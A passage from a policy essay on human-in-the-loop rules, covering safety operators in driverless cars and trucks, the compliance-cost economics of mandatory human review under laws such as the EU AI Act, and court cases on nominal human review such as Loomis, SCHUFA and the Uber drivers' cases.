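Elsewhere the dispute is mostly about taxis. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a "human safety operator" in autonomous vehicles and have the city study the vehicles' effects, including on jobs. A matching bill in the Massachusetts legislature would apply statewide. The main target is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In late October 2026, Petersen (2026) reported on a rally in neighbouring Cambridge in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*. Several groups testified to the Transportation Committee about the cars' economic and safety risks.

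The Minneapolis council passed an ordinance requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and the council failed to override him, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (15 October 2026). Supporters cite safety and possible job losses for Uber and Lyft drivers, MPR News reports in *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring drivers inside them* (2026) describes a proposal that would also have guaranteed the "safety monitors" at least a minimum wage. The wage guarantee protects workers and does nothing to prevent crashes, but a law can sensibly have both aims.

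### Do driverless cars crash less?

Waymo has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Its safety researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with human driving in the same cities. They counted every crash a vehicle was involved in, whoever caused it. They calculated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates, adjusting for the streets where Waymo drives most and for minor injury crashes that people never report.

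Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They were in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo later reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury over 96 million miles up to June 2025.

A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al., 2024) found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. Compared with people driving the newest cars, many with features such as automatic braking, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. These results answer the objection that Waymo does better only because the average human drives an older car.

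Another objection is that Waymo's employees worked on both studies, though anyone can check much of the crash data, because American carmakers must report these crashes to the federal regulator. Waymo also chooses where it operates, and the human benchmark covers city streets, so the studies provide little evidence about safety in snow or on high-speed freeways. The police-report benchmark includes drunk and reckless drivers. That suits a passenger who would otherwise take any car on the road, but it is too lenient for one who would otherwise ride with a sober professional driver.

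The record is also too short to show much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every traffic death, so the average rate implies only about half a death in 56.7 million miles.

Some failures barely show up in crash statistics. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses in several incidents. A software fault like this affects the whole fleet at once. A person in the car would probably have noticed it the first time, which is an argument for keeping a person on board.

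### What a safety operator adds

All of these studies compare a driverless car with a human driver. The relevant comparison for a human-presence rule is between a driverless car and the same car with an operator watching it. Waymo published some evidence on this early in its testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and simulations showed 29 more that would have happened if the operators had not taken over. On those figures, the operators prevented about 60% of contacts, though probably none of the 47 would have caused a severe injury.

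Operators can also wrongly override the software. In October 2018, a Waymo operator in Mountain View, California, took control to avoid a car moving into his lane, and hit a motorcyclist. Waymo's simulation indicated that the software would have slowed down and avoided the collision.

An operator was clearly useful in 2019. As the cars improve, the operator has fewer crashes left to prevent, but the operator's wage still makes rides more expensive, so some passengers will go back to ordinary cars. Suppose that ordinary drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and driverless cars would injure 20, in line with Waymo's 80% reduction. A perfect operator would prevent all 20 injuries. But if more than a fifth of the travel shifts back to ordinary cars, their drivers would injure more than 20 people, and the rule would make the roads more dangerous.

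This argument works only where driverless vehicles are already much safer than human drivers. Where they are no safer, moving travel back to human drivers does not increase injuries, and an attentive operator on board makes travel safer.

### The Tempe crash

Both of California's official analyses express doubt that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, partly because one killed a person in Tempe, Arizona. But that car had a safety operator in it when it happened.

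On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

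Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving, and relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking system usually prevented the collision. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. Uber had cut its test-car crews from two people to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

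Tempe is only one crash, but it shows that a rule has to keep operators attentive if they are to prevent crashes. Like the official who reads 200 correct decisions a day, a safety operator spends hours watching a car do nothing wrong. AB 316 would have required operators to have training and the right licence for the vehicle, but neither would have kept Vasquez off her phone. A law aimed at crashes could add cameras that detect when the operator looks away, limits on shift length, or a second person. Each would probably improve safety more than just requiring someone to be on board.

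### Trucks

There is much less evidence about trucks. Aurora began commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and passed 100,000 driverless miles that autumn, far fewer than Waymo. Within weeks of starting, it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, though Aurora said the system didn't need one. No law required the observer, so at least one established manufacturer thought a person on board was worth having, whether for safety or for its reputation.

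Waymo's results don't transfer easily to trucks, which can weigh 80,000 pounds loaded, travel at freeway speeds and take much longer to stop than cars. According to the AB 316 analysis, 83% of the people killed in large-truck crashes were outside the truck, so the public bears most of the risk from a mistake.

In 63% of fatal crashes involving large trucks, the critical event was something else entering the truck's lane, such as another vehicle or a person. Investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32% of the truck drivers and 55% of the passenger vehicle drivers. Eliminating truck drivers' errors would therefore prevent fewer deaths than the industry's safety claims might suggest. Faster braking could prevent some of the remaining deaths, but trucks can have automatic braking and still keep a driver in the cab.

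The 500,000 miles that California requires in each phase are also too few to show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. The analysis gives a human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles for all vehicles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 0.4 injuries per phase and have about a two-in-three chance of finishing a phase with none.

A temporary rule requiring a human on board is easier to defend for trucks than for Waymo's cars, because nobody yet has the evidence to justify removing the operator from trucks. Supporters of the rule also cannot show that trucks are more dangerous without an operator.

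### Telling a safety rule from a protective one

The Teamsters only partly fit Yandle's theory. His bootleggers stay in the background, but the union argues openly about both jobs and safety. It acts as both bootlegger and Baptist, alongside highway safety groups with no jobs at stake. The union's financial motive is a good reason to check its safety argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Truck drivers also know things about freeway driving that few legislators know, and they share the road with the vehicles they are warning about.

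The companies on the other side have just as much at stake. Drivers' wages and other labour account for roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, according to research cited in the AB 316 analysis, so the industry stands to gain from cutting the jobs that the union stands to lose. The industry also makes a moral case, which Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, summarises as saving lives and easing a shortage of drivers.

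Companies also control much of the evidence about their own safety. Ten days after Newsom vetoed AB 316, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless Cruise taxi stopped and then drove over her. An operator in the taxi might well have realised that she was underneath. According to the AB 2286 analysis, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit only after discovering that the company had not shown it the full video.

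A legislature may also decide openly that it wants to protect drivers' jobs, or slow their loss so that people have time to retrain. Crootof and colleagues include preserving human jobs among the roles that lawmakers may want a required person to fill. The legislature can then weigh the rule against other ways of helping, such as paying drivers to retrain, and against the higher price of freight. If it calls the same rule a safety rule, nobody makes that comparison, and the rule may remain even if crash data improve, because safety was not the reason for it.

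It helps to know whether supporters can name a result that would change their minds. AB 2286 partly did this by requesting a report that could recommend removing the operator, but the report would have covered employment as well as safety, and politicians could have ignored it. The DMV's rules state conditions for removing the safety driver, although meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence about serious crashes. "No substitute for a human driver" allows no such condition.

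The details of a rule can also suggest whether its supporters are mainly concerned with safety. A safety rule should be strictest where the risk is highest and least understood, and should say what the operator has to do. Supporters who care mainly about crashes should also be willing to accept a substitute that prevents as many, such as remote supervision or a limit on crash rates. In Yandle's account, bootleggers support closing liquor shops on Sunday but have no interest in a law against drinking on Sunday. A union that opposed every substitute for an onboard operator would seem similarly self-interested, as would a company that opposed requiring a safety driver but refused to release data that could show the driver was unnecessary.

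The best evidence would come from running the same vehicles on the same roads with and without an operator. Researchers could record every takeover, simulate what would have happened without it, and count the crashes that operators prevented and those they caused. California's two test phases come close to this. Serious crashes will be too rare to compare, but the DMV now also collects data on more frequent events, such as hard braking, system failures and vehicles that stop and can't move. The software will improve between the phases, which would still skew the comparison. The DMV could make it much fairer by requiring each company to keep operators in some of its trucks, chosen at random, during the driverless phase.

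## Compliance costs and large firms

Critics who say that human-in-the-loop rules protect incumbents often treat two different complaints as one. The first is that the rules favour firms and professions that rely on human labour over automated entrants. For example, a radiology practice whose doctors read every scan would gain from a rule that made AI services hire radiologists too. The second is that the rules favour large AI companies over small ones. Google, for instance, would gain from a rule whose paperwork a start-up couldn't afford. A single rule can have both effects or neither, depending on the kind of cost it creates.

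### The cost of each decision

Part of the cost of human review is fixed, meaning that a firm pays it however many decisions its system makes. The firm has to document the system, build an interface that shows reviewers each case, and train them. The rest is the reviewers' time, which grows with every decision. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of decisions, w the reviewer's hourly wage and t the hours spent on each decision, then

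cost per decision = F/q + w × t

Suppose the fixed cost is $200,000, and a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes on each decision.

| Number of decisions | Fixed cost per decision | Reviewer's time | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| 100,000 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 1 million | $0.20 | $5.00 | $5.20 |
| 10 million | $0.02 | $5.00 | $5.02 |

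The smallest firm pays almost five times as much per decision as the largest, entirely because of the fixed cost. A rule that required only five minutes of a reviewer's time would cost each firm $5 per decision.

Now compare the automated service with a person who does the whole job in 15 minutes, at the same wage, for $15. If the software costs $0.10 per decision, its advantage is $14.90. Once a reviewer has to check each decision, the service costs $5.10 and the advantage falls to $9.90, even before any fixed cost. The size of the cut depends heavily on what the law says:

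| What the law requires | Cost of the automated service | Advantage over the $15 job |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.10 | $14.90 |
| Review on request, if 2% of people ask | $0.20 | $14.80 |
| Review of denials only, if 10% of decisions are denials | $0.60 | $14.40 |
| Five-minute review of every decision | $5.10 | $9.90 |
| Ten-minute review of every decision | $10.10 | $4.90 |
| Five-minute review of every decision by a specialist at $180 an hour | $15.10 | −$0.10 |

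Rules that cover only contested or harmful decisions barely affect the entrant, but a rule that requires a reviewer from an expensive profession can eliminate the entrant's advantage. The reviewer may also earn more than the worker the software replaced. McClune describes companies that laid off senior staff and then rehired them as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software. At $90 an hour, the five-minute review costs $7.50 and the entrant's advantage falls to $7.40.

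Lawmakers who try to prevent rubber-stamping make the rule more useful, but they also make it protect incumbents more. A reviewer who glances at a case for ten seconds adds 17 cents to its cost. One who works through the file for 15 minutes repeats the whole job, which eliminates the saving from using AI.

A human-review rule can be justified even if it also protects incumbents, as long as the errors that review prevents would do more harm than the review costs.

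When the fixed cost is added back, the two complaints combine. An automated service with 10,000 decisions costs $25.10 per decision, $10.10 more than a person doing the job by hand. It becomes cheaper only above about 20,200 decisions. Only large automated firms can still undercut the human worker, so the rule protects the human worker from small entrants and large automated firms from smaller competitors.

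### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may welcome a cost that its competitors must also bear. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market and may never recover its losses. Raising competitors' costs is profitable immediately, even if they stay in the market, because competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, and the firm can then raise its own price or sell more. The paper lists government regulation among the ways to do this, along with exclusive contracts and advertising races.

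They also worked out that a dominant firm gains from the strategy if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does. The price rises more when the rule adds more to competitors' cost of serving one more customer, and when competitors can pass on more of that increase. They can pass on more when customers have few alternatives.

Suppose a rule adds $5 per decision to the cost of automated services, and the market price rises by half that amount. A firm that already does the work by hand has no new costs, so it earns $2.50 more on each sale. A large AI company also gets the extra $2.50, but its costs rise by $5.02, so it earns $2.52 less on each sale. An incumbent that relies on human workers therefore has a clear motive to support mandatory review of every decision, while the large AI company has a motive to oppose it unless the rule drives competitors out.

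Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit from a fixed cost that falls on it as heavily as on its competitors. For example, two identical AI companies might each earn $400,000 a year before fixed costs of $250,000, leaving a profit of $150,000. Either would earn $900,000 before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. If a new rule adds $200,000 to each company's fixed costs, each would lose $50,000 a year if both stayed. If one leaves, the other makes $450,000 a year, three times its profit before the rule.

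Only the company that stays in the market can benefit, and Hviid and Olczak point out that it needn't be the more efficient of the two and may simply have moved first. They also say that raising variable costs, such as a reviewer's time, typically isn't profitable for a firm if its own costs rise as much as its competitors'. So the argument that human-in-the-loop rules favour large AI companies depends on the cost of the documentation, interfaces and training that come with review, and hardly at all on the reviewer's wage.

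The claim about firms built on human labour has an older source. *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, a 1968 paper by the economist Oliver Williamson, analysed the Pennington case, a lawsuit from the American coal industry. A small operator had accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of agreeing on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large companies had mechanised while the small mines still relied on manual labour, so the same wage increase added more to the cost of a ton of coal from a small mine. Williamson reasoned that a large company could benefit from paying higher wages because the increase hurt its competitors more.

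In coal, the firms with machines could gain from making labour more expensive. Human-in-the-loop rules instead burden the firms with machines, which in AI are often the entrants, by forcing them to buy labour they would not otherwise use. In both cases, a cost that looks equal on paper falls mainly on one way of producing.

Chappell, Kimenyi and Mayer (1992), in *The Impact of Unionization on the Entry of Firms*, tested Williamson's idea on 323 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1977. Fewer firms entered the more heavily unionised industries. The effect was more than twice as large where small firms used more labour, relative to sales, than the four largest firms did, and it was statistically significant only there. These results fit Williamson's account and support the general point that labour costs keep out the firms that need the most labour. But unionised industries may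 differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and they say their results don't settle how unions deter entry. Nobody has run the same test on firms required by law to hire reviewers.

### Firm size and the burden of regulation

If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, its share of spending should fall as firms grow. The most detailed American evidence shows this pattern only among firms above a certain size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely they related to regulation, then used government survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on such tasks between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.34% on the narrowest definition and 3.33% on one that included tax compliance.

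The share spent on compliance rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. The peak was 47% higher than the share in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. Exemptions for small businesses are consistent with the rise. Fixed costs are consistent with the fall, as the largest firms hand compliance to specialists instead of spreading it among many employees. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that uneven enforcement explained the pattern.

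On this evidence, regulation tends to favour large firms over medium-sized ones, while the smallest avoid much of it. But the figures don't separate out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, and they omit paid work by outside lawyers and consultants. A new company faces these costs at the outset, and the data cover only existing firms, so they leave out companies that never opened because of these costs.

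In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on new products by following 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the value they would otherwise have got from apps. The estimate doesn't count gains in privacy.

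Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside companies that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, more than 27,000 leading websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

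These results are good evidence that a law with broad duties can reduce the number of small firms, but they are weak evidence about human review. The GDPR does restrict solely automated decisions, but a flashlight app or a supplier of visitor statistics rarely makes decisions with legal effects. The costs that drove them out came from rules on consent and personal data. Hardly any studies separate the effect of human review from that of the other duties imposed with it, so the claim that review itself favours large firms still rests mostly on theory and arithmetic.

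### What human oversight costs under the AI Act

Before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked for a separate estimate of the cost of human oversight. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, put it at €7,764 a year for an average AI system. That consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for extra software and €864 for 27 hours of other staff time. The total is about a quarter of the €29,277 they estimated for all five technical requirements in the draft law, which also cover matters such as training data and accuracy.

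This estimate covers watching a system, not approving its decisions. A tenth of a full-time job is about 170 hours a year, enough for roughly 2,000 five-minute reviews. Reviewing 10,000 decisions would take 833 hours and, at the study's rate of €32 an hour, cost about €26,700, more than three times the whole estimate for oversight. Reviewing 10 million would cost about €26.7 million. The low figure is reasonable for Article 14, which seldom requires approval of each output, but not for laws that do require it.

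Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the figure is uncertain because they didn't know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept as meaningful, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews, found that the human oversight provisions were still a concern four years later.

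The Act's large fixed cost comes instead from the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company without such a system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set it up and have one product assessed, and then €71,400 a year. By their figures, a company with 100 employees would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year, and one with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000, about 80% as much. They assumed the fixed share of the cost instead of measuring it, so the exact ratio is a guess, though some large fixed element is hard to avoid.

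Renda and colleagues expected spending on a quality management system to deter new entrants more than established companies, which often already have one. Some of the people they interviewed said they might avoid regulated products altogether. Still, Renda and colleagues thought the effect on small firms' survival would probably be moderate if the law covered only high-risk systems, as it does. If the AI Act turns out to favour large companies, spending on quality management will have contributed far more than the €7,764 for human oversight.

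Lobbyists and researchers have used these numbers loosely. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that it would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected, on behalf of the team that produced the original study, that the Center had applied the study's 17% cost increase to all AI spending, although the team assumed that only about 10% of systems would count as high-risk. The 17% also applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. The team itself projected a cost of about €1.5 billion for 2025, including the cost of assessing products.

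The Center's analyst, Ben Mueller, replied that his figure included quality management systems. Commission staff said it would be "misleading" to count them, because most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). If the staff were right about most companies, the cost falls on the minority without such a system, which is likely to include start-ups, so the average cost can be low even when the burden on new firms is high.

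Papers still cite the disputed figures despite the correction. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) mentions compliance costs of up to 17% and as high as €400,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both figures and argues that such costs tempt companies to get around the law. The €400,000 figure is the top of the range for a company that starts with nothing in place, so it is a fair warning for some start-ups but doesn't describe the typical firm.

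### Making compliance cheaper for small firms

Lawmakers can reduce the fixed cost for small firms without removing the reviewer. If a shared tool cut that cost from $200,000 to $20,000, the firm with 10,000 decisions would pay $7 per decision instead of $25, compared with $5.02 for the large firm.

The European Union took this route when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the bodies that assess products must accept it. They may also set up a simplified quality management system, an option the Act previously limited to the smallest firms. They get priority access to the regulatory sandbox that the EU's AI Office may set up, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. Some of the relief, including the form and the sandbox access, also applies to "small mid-cap" companies,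 which have fewer than 750 employees.

The extension is sensible because the burden in the American data peaked at about 500 employees. A threshold of 250, the EU's usual limit for a medium-sized company, would have excluded the firms that seem to need the help most. Any threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it, but a higher one affects fewer of them. The amendments keep the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 the same for firms of every size, so a small company saves on forms and procedures but still pays the same for reviewers.

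Shared tools could cut the fixed cost further. Representatives of small firms told Renda and colleagues that they wanted common platforms for testing and legal advice. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, propose a public platform on which companies would audit their own systems every year. They also think vague terms in the Act deter investment by creating a risk of liability, and that clearer definitions would cost taxpayers little. Compliance checkers for the Act already exist, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) evaluates some of them.

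How much such tools save depends on what regulators accept as proof. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests will range from simple checklists, such as checking for a stop button, to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific setting. A small firm can complete a checklist in an afternoon. An experiment needs enough participants and cases to produce a reliable answer, and costs about the same whether the firm has ten customers or ten million. Experiments give better evidence but cost more, so requiring them favors large firms unless somebody shares the cost. Performance standards have the same problem.

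The AI Act's split between providers and deployers shifts some of the burden, because a provider can spread the cost of designing for oversight over all its customers. A small bank that buys the system pays a share of that cost through the price and supplies the staff to do the oversight. For buyers, human oversight seems to be mostly a cost per decision, so size gives them little advantage.

But the two parties have to agree on who does what. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that, until the Act's duties apply in late 2027, contracts will largely determine whether the human fallback is real. A small customer negotiating with a large AI company may end up promising oversight that the system's design makes difficult.

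### Does a cost per decision really treat firms equally?

The formula uses the same reviewer wage and review time for every firm, but in practice these differ somewhat. A large firm can spend money to shorten reviews. Suppose a $1 million improvement to the interface cuts each review from five minutes to four. A firm with 10 million decisions saves $10 million. A firm with 10,000 decisions saves only $10,000, so it would never make the investment. If small firms can buy the better interface from a supplier, most of this advantage disappears.

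Small firms also have trouble keeping a reviewer busy. Ten thousand five-minute reviews a year fill only about half of a full-time job, but if the law requires prompt answers, someone must be available even when no cases are waiting. A large team can handle a surge in cases that would overwhelm one person. Small firms could share reviewers, as small hospitals share specialists, if the law lets outside contractors do the work.

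These advantages are much smaller than the $20 gap that the fixed cost created in the first example. A legislature that wanted human review but worried about market concentration could require little documentation, so that most of the cost came from the reviewer's time. But it would then know less about whether the review worked.

### What AI companies have lobbied for

Large AI companies have mostly tried to escape human-in-the-loop rules in Europe. If the rules mainly helped these companies, we would expect the companies to ask for them. Billy Perrigo (2023), in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. A high-risk label would have brought all the associated duties, including human oversight. Google and Microsoft had similarly argued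 that the strictest requirements should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build the general system. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years.

The formula makes this unsurprising. A company with 10 million decisions pays $50.2 million for review, while one with 10,000 pays $250,000. The large company pays less per decision, but it has far more money at stake and can afford lobbyists. Mandatory review also slows adoption of the product it sells, no matter which of its customers has to pay the reviewers.

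A company's opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the rule would leave competition unharmed, because the company may prefer no rule and still do better than its smaller competitors under one. Google and Microsoft's position would also have moved costs from the builders of general systems to the firms that use them, many of which are much smaller. And large AI companies have not opposed every kind of regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models.

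A licence is almost entirely a fixed cost, which a company with a billion users hardly notices, whereas the cost of mandatory human approval rises almost in proportion to the number of decisions. A large AI company that wanted to handicap smaller competitors would therefore support licences, audits and documentation but oppose mandatory review, so its support for a bill deserves the most scrutiny when the bill requires a lot of paperwork. Professions whose members would do the reviewing have an incentive to support mandatory review, because they gain from the hours of work it requires and from any clause that reserves that work for them.

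## Whether required review makes unsafe systems acceptable

Green argues that a human-in-the-loop rule can legitimize systems that lawmakers would otherwise have rejected, and so bring them into use. A company may be glad to pay for reviewers if the alternative is a ban on its product.

Suppose an agency wants software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. Some legislators plan to vote against it because they have heard that such software makes many mistakes. The agency promises that an employee will review every flag before anyone loses money, so the legislators drop their opposition and the agency starts using the software. But the employee approves nearly every flag, so claimants are harmed by the mistakes that worried the legislators, who have stopped asking about them.

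The argument fails if the employee catches most of the mistakes, as Allegheny County's call screeners did when scores were too low. It also fails if the legislature would have approved the software anyway, because then the promise of review didn't change the outcome. Green cites many studies on the first point, most of which support him, but he offers much less evidence on the second. His 41 documents show what officials said about human review, but they can't show what those officials would have done without it.

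Green concludes that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive when they doubt the algorithm's accuracy, but less so when the software lacks information that a person has, such as what a caller told the hotline. An agency can then reasonably expect overrides even if the software works as designed.

Agencies can also promote a tool as accurate, then point to human review when critics object. Austria's public employment service has an algorithm that informs decisions about what help to give each job seeker. According to Green, the agency promotes the algorithm as objective and precise, but answers critics by calling it a "second opinion" that a person must review. If the algorithm judges better than the caseworkers, their review offers little reassurance. The two claims are consistent only if caseworkers can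 tell when the algorithm is wrong, which the agency would have to show.

### *State v. Loomis*

Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a criminal case the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales.

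The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as a reason for a tougher sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. He gave Loomis six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't check their accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. He also objected that the scores described groups instead of him personally, and that the tool took his sex into account. The court was also concerned that nobody had tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. It ordered that future reports list these and other problems for the judge.

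But the court let judges keep using the scores, and their discretion was central to its reasoning. It expected them to disregard a score that didn't fit the defendant, and required them to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. It found no violation in Loomis's case because the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight" and said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

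Green sees a contradiction here. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, which is what worried the court. If judges may use a score only when they would have reached the same result anyway, it can't improve any sentence. The contradiction is narrower than he suggests, because the court also allowed judges to use the scores in setting the terms of supervision, such as drug testing or how often someone must report. A score can change those terms without sending anyone to prison.

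However, the evidence that the judge's discretion had worked was weak. He had seen the warning about what the scores were for, but the list of cautions about their accuracy didn't exist yet. The main evidence that COMPAS had not influenced him was his own statement at a later hearing. Green points to research in which people changed their decisions in response to an algorithm without noticing, so the judge could have been sincere and still wrong.

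### The word "solely"

Under the GDPR, adding a human reviewer can remove a person's protections. Someone who faces a solely automated decision is entitled to learn about the logic behind it. If the decision is permitted because of a contract or the person's consent, they can also obtain human intervention and contest the result. These particular rights no longer apply if a clerk takes a real part in the decision. An organisation that does not want to explain its software therefore has a reason to appoint a clerk who takes part in name only.

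Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The directive would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, so a company could have gained by describing its system as having a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues go too far in suggesting that people lose all GDPR protection once a human is involved, because the GDPR's general requirements still apply, including those on the accuracy and security of personal data.

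Courts have started to close the loophole. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

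If the court had accepted this, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked. The court ruled instead that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

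The Wisconsin and European courts both had to assess how much a score influenced a decision. The Wisconsin court accepted the judge's own account of one case, while the European court relied on a finding about what banks usually do. Evidence of usual practice is harder for a nominal reviewer to evade.

The SCHUFA ruling, though, concerns a score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't directly settle the case of an employee who rubber-stamps the output of the employer's own software. The court also set no threshold for "strongly". If a bank's staff approved loans for a third of the applicants with low scores, lawyers could argue either way.

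In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review was only nominal in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber said that its Risk team in Cracow had manually investigated each possible fraud its software flagged. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act, so the dismissals counted as solely automated. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim about its reviewers, according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers.

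The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information explaining its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber didn't fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023) reports.

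The drivers won because Uber had to prove that its reviewers did something. If the drivers had needed to prove that a team in another country had not read their files, they would probably have lost. Similar rulings still depend on someone going to court. Green makes this objection to rights of human review in general, because people can use them only after they have been harmed, and many lack the money or knowledge to try. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the European ruling, after which her case went back to the German court.

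### How a regulator can recognise a formality

*Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, uses hiring to illustrate what Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act means by meaningful involvement. Managers who use software to score candidates are meaningfully involved if they decide themselves whether to advance or reject each one. If they look only at high scorers, their involvement isn't meaningful, because the software has rejected everyone else. Having helped to design the scoring model doesn't count either.

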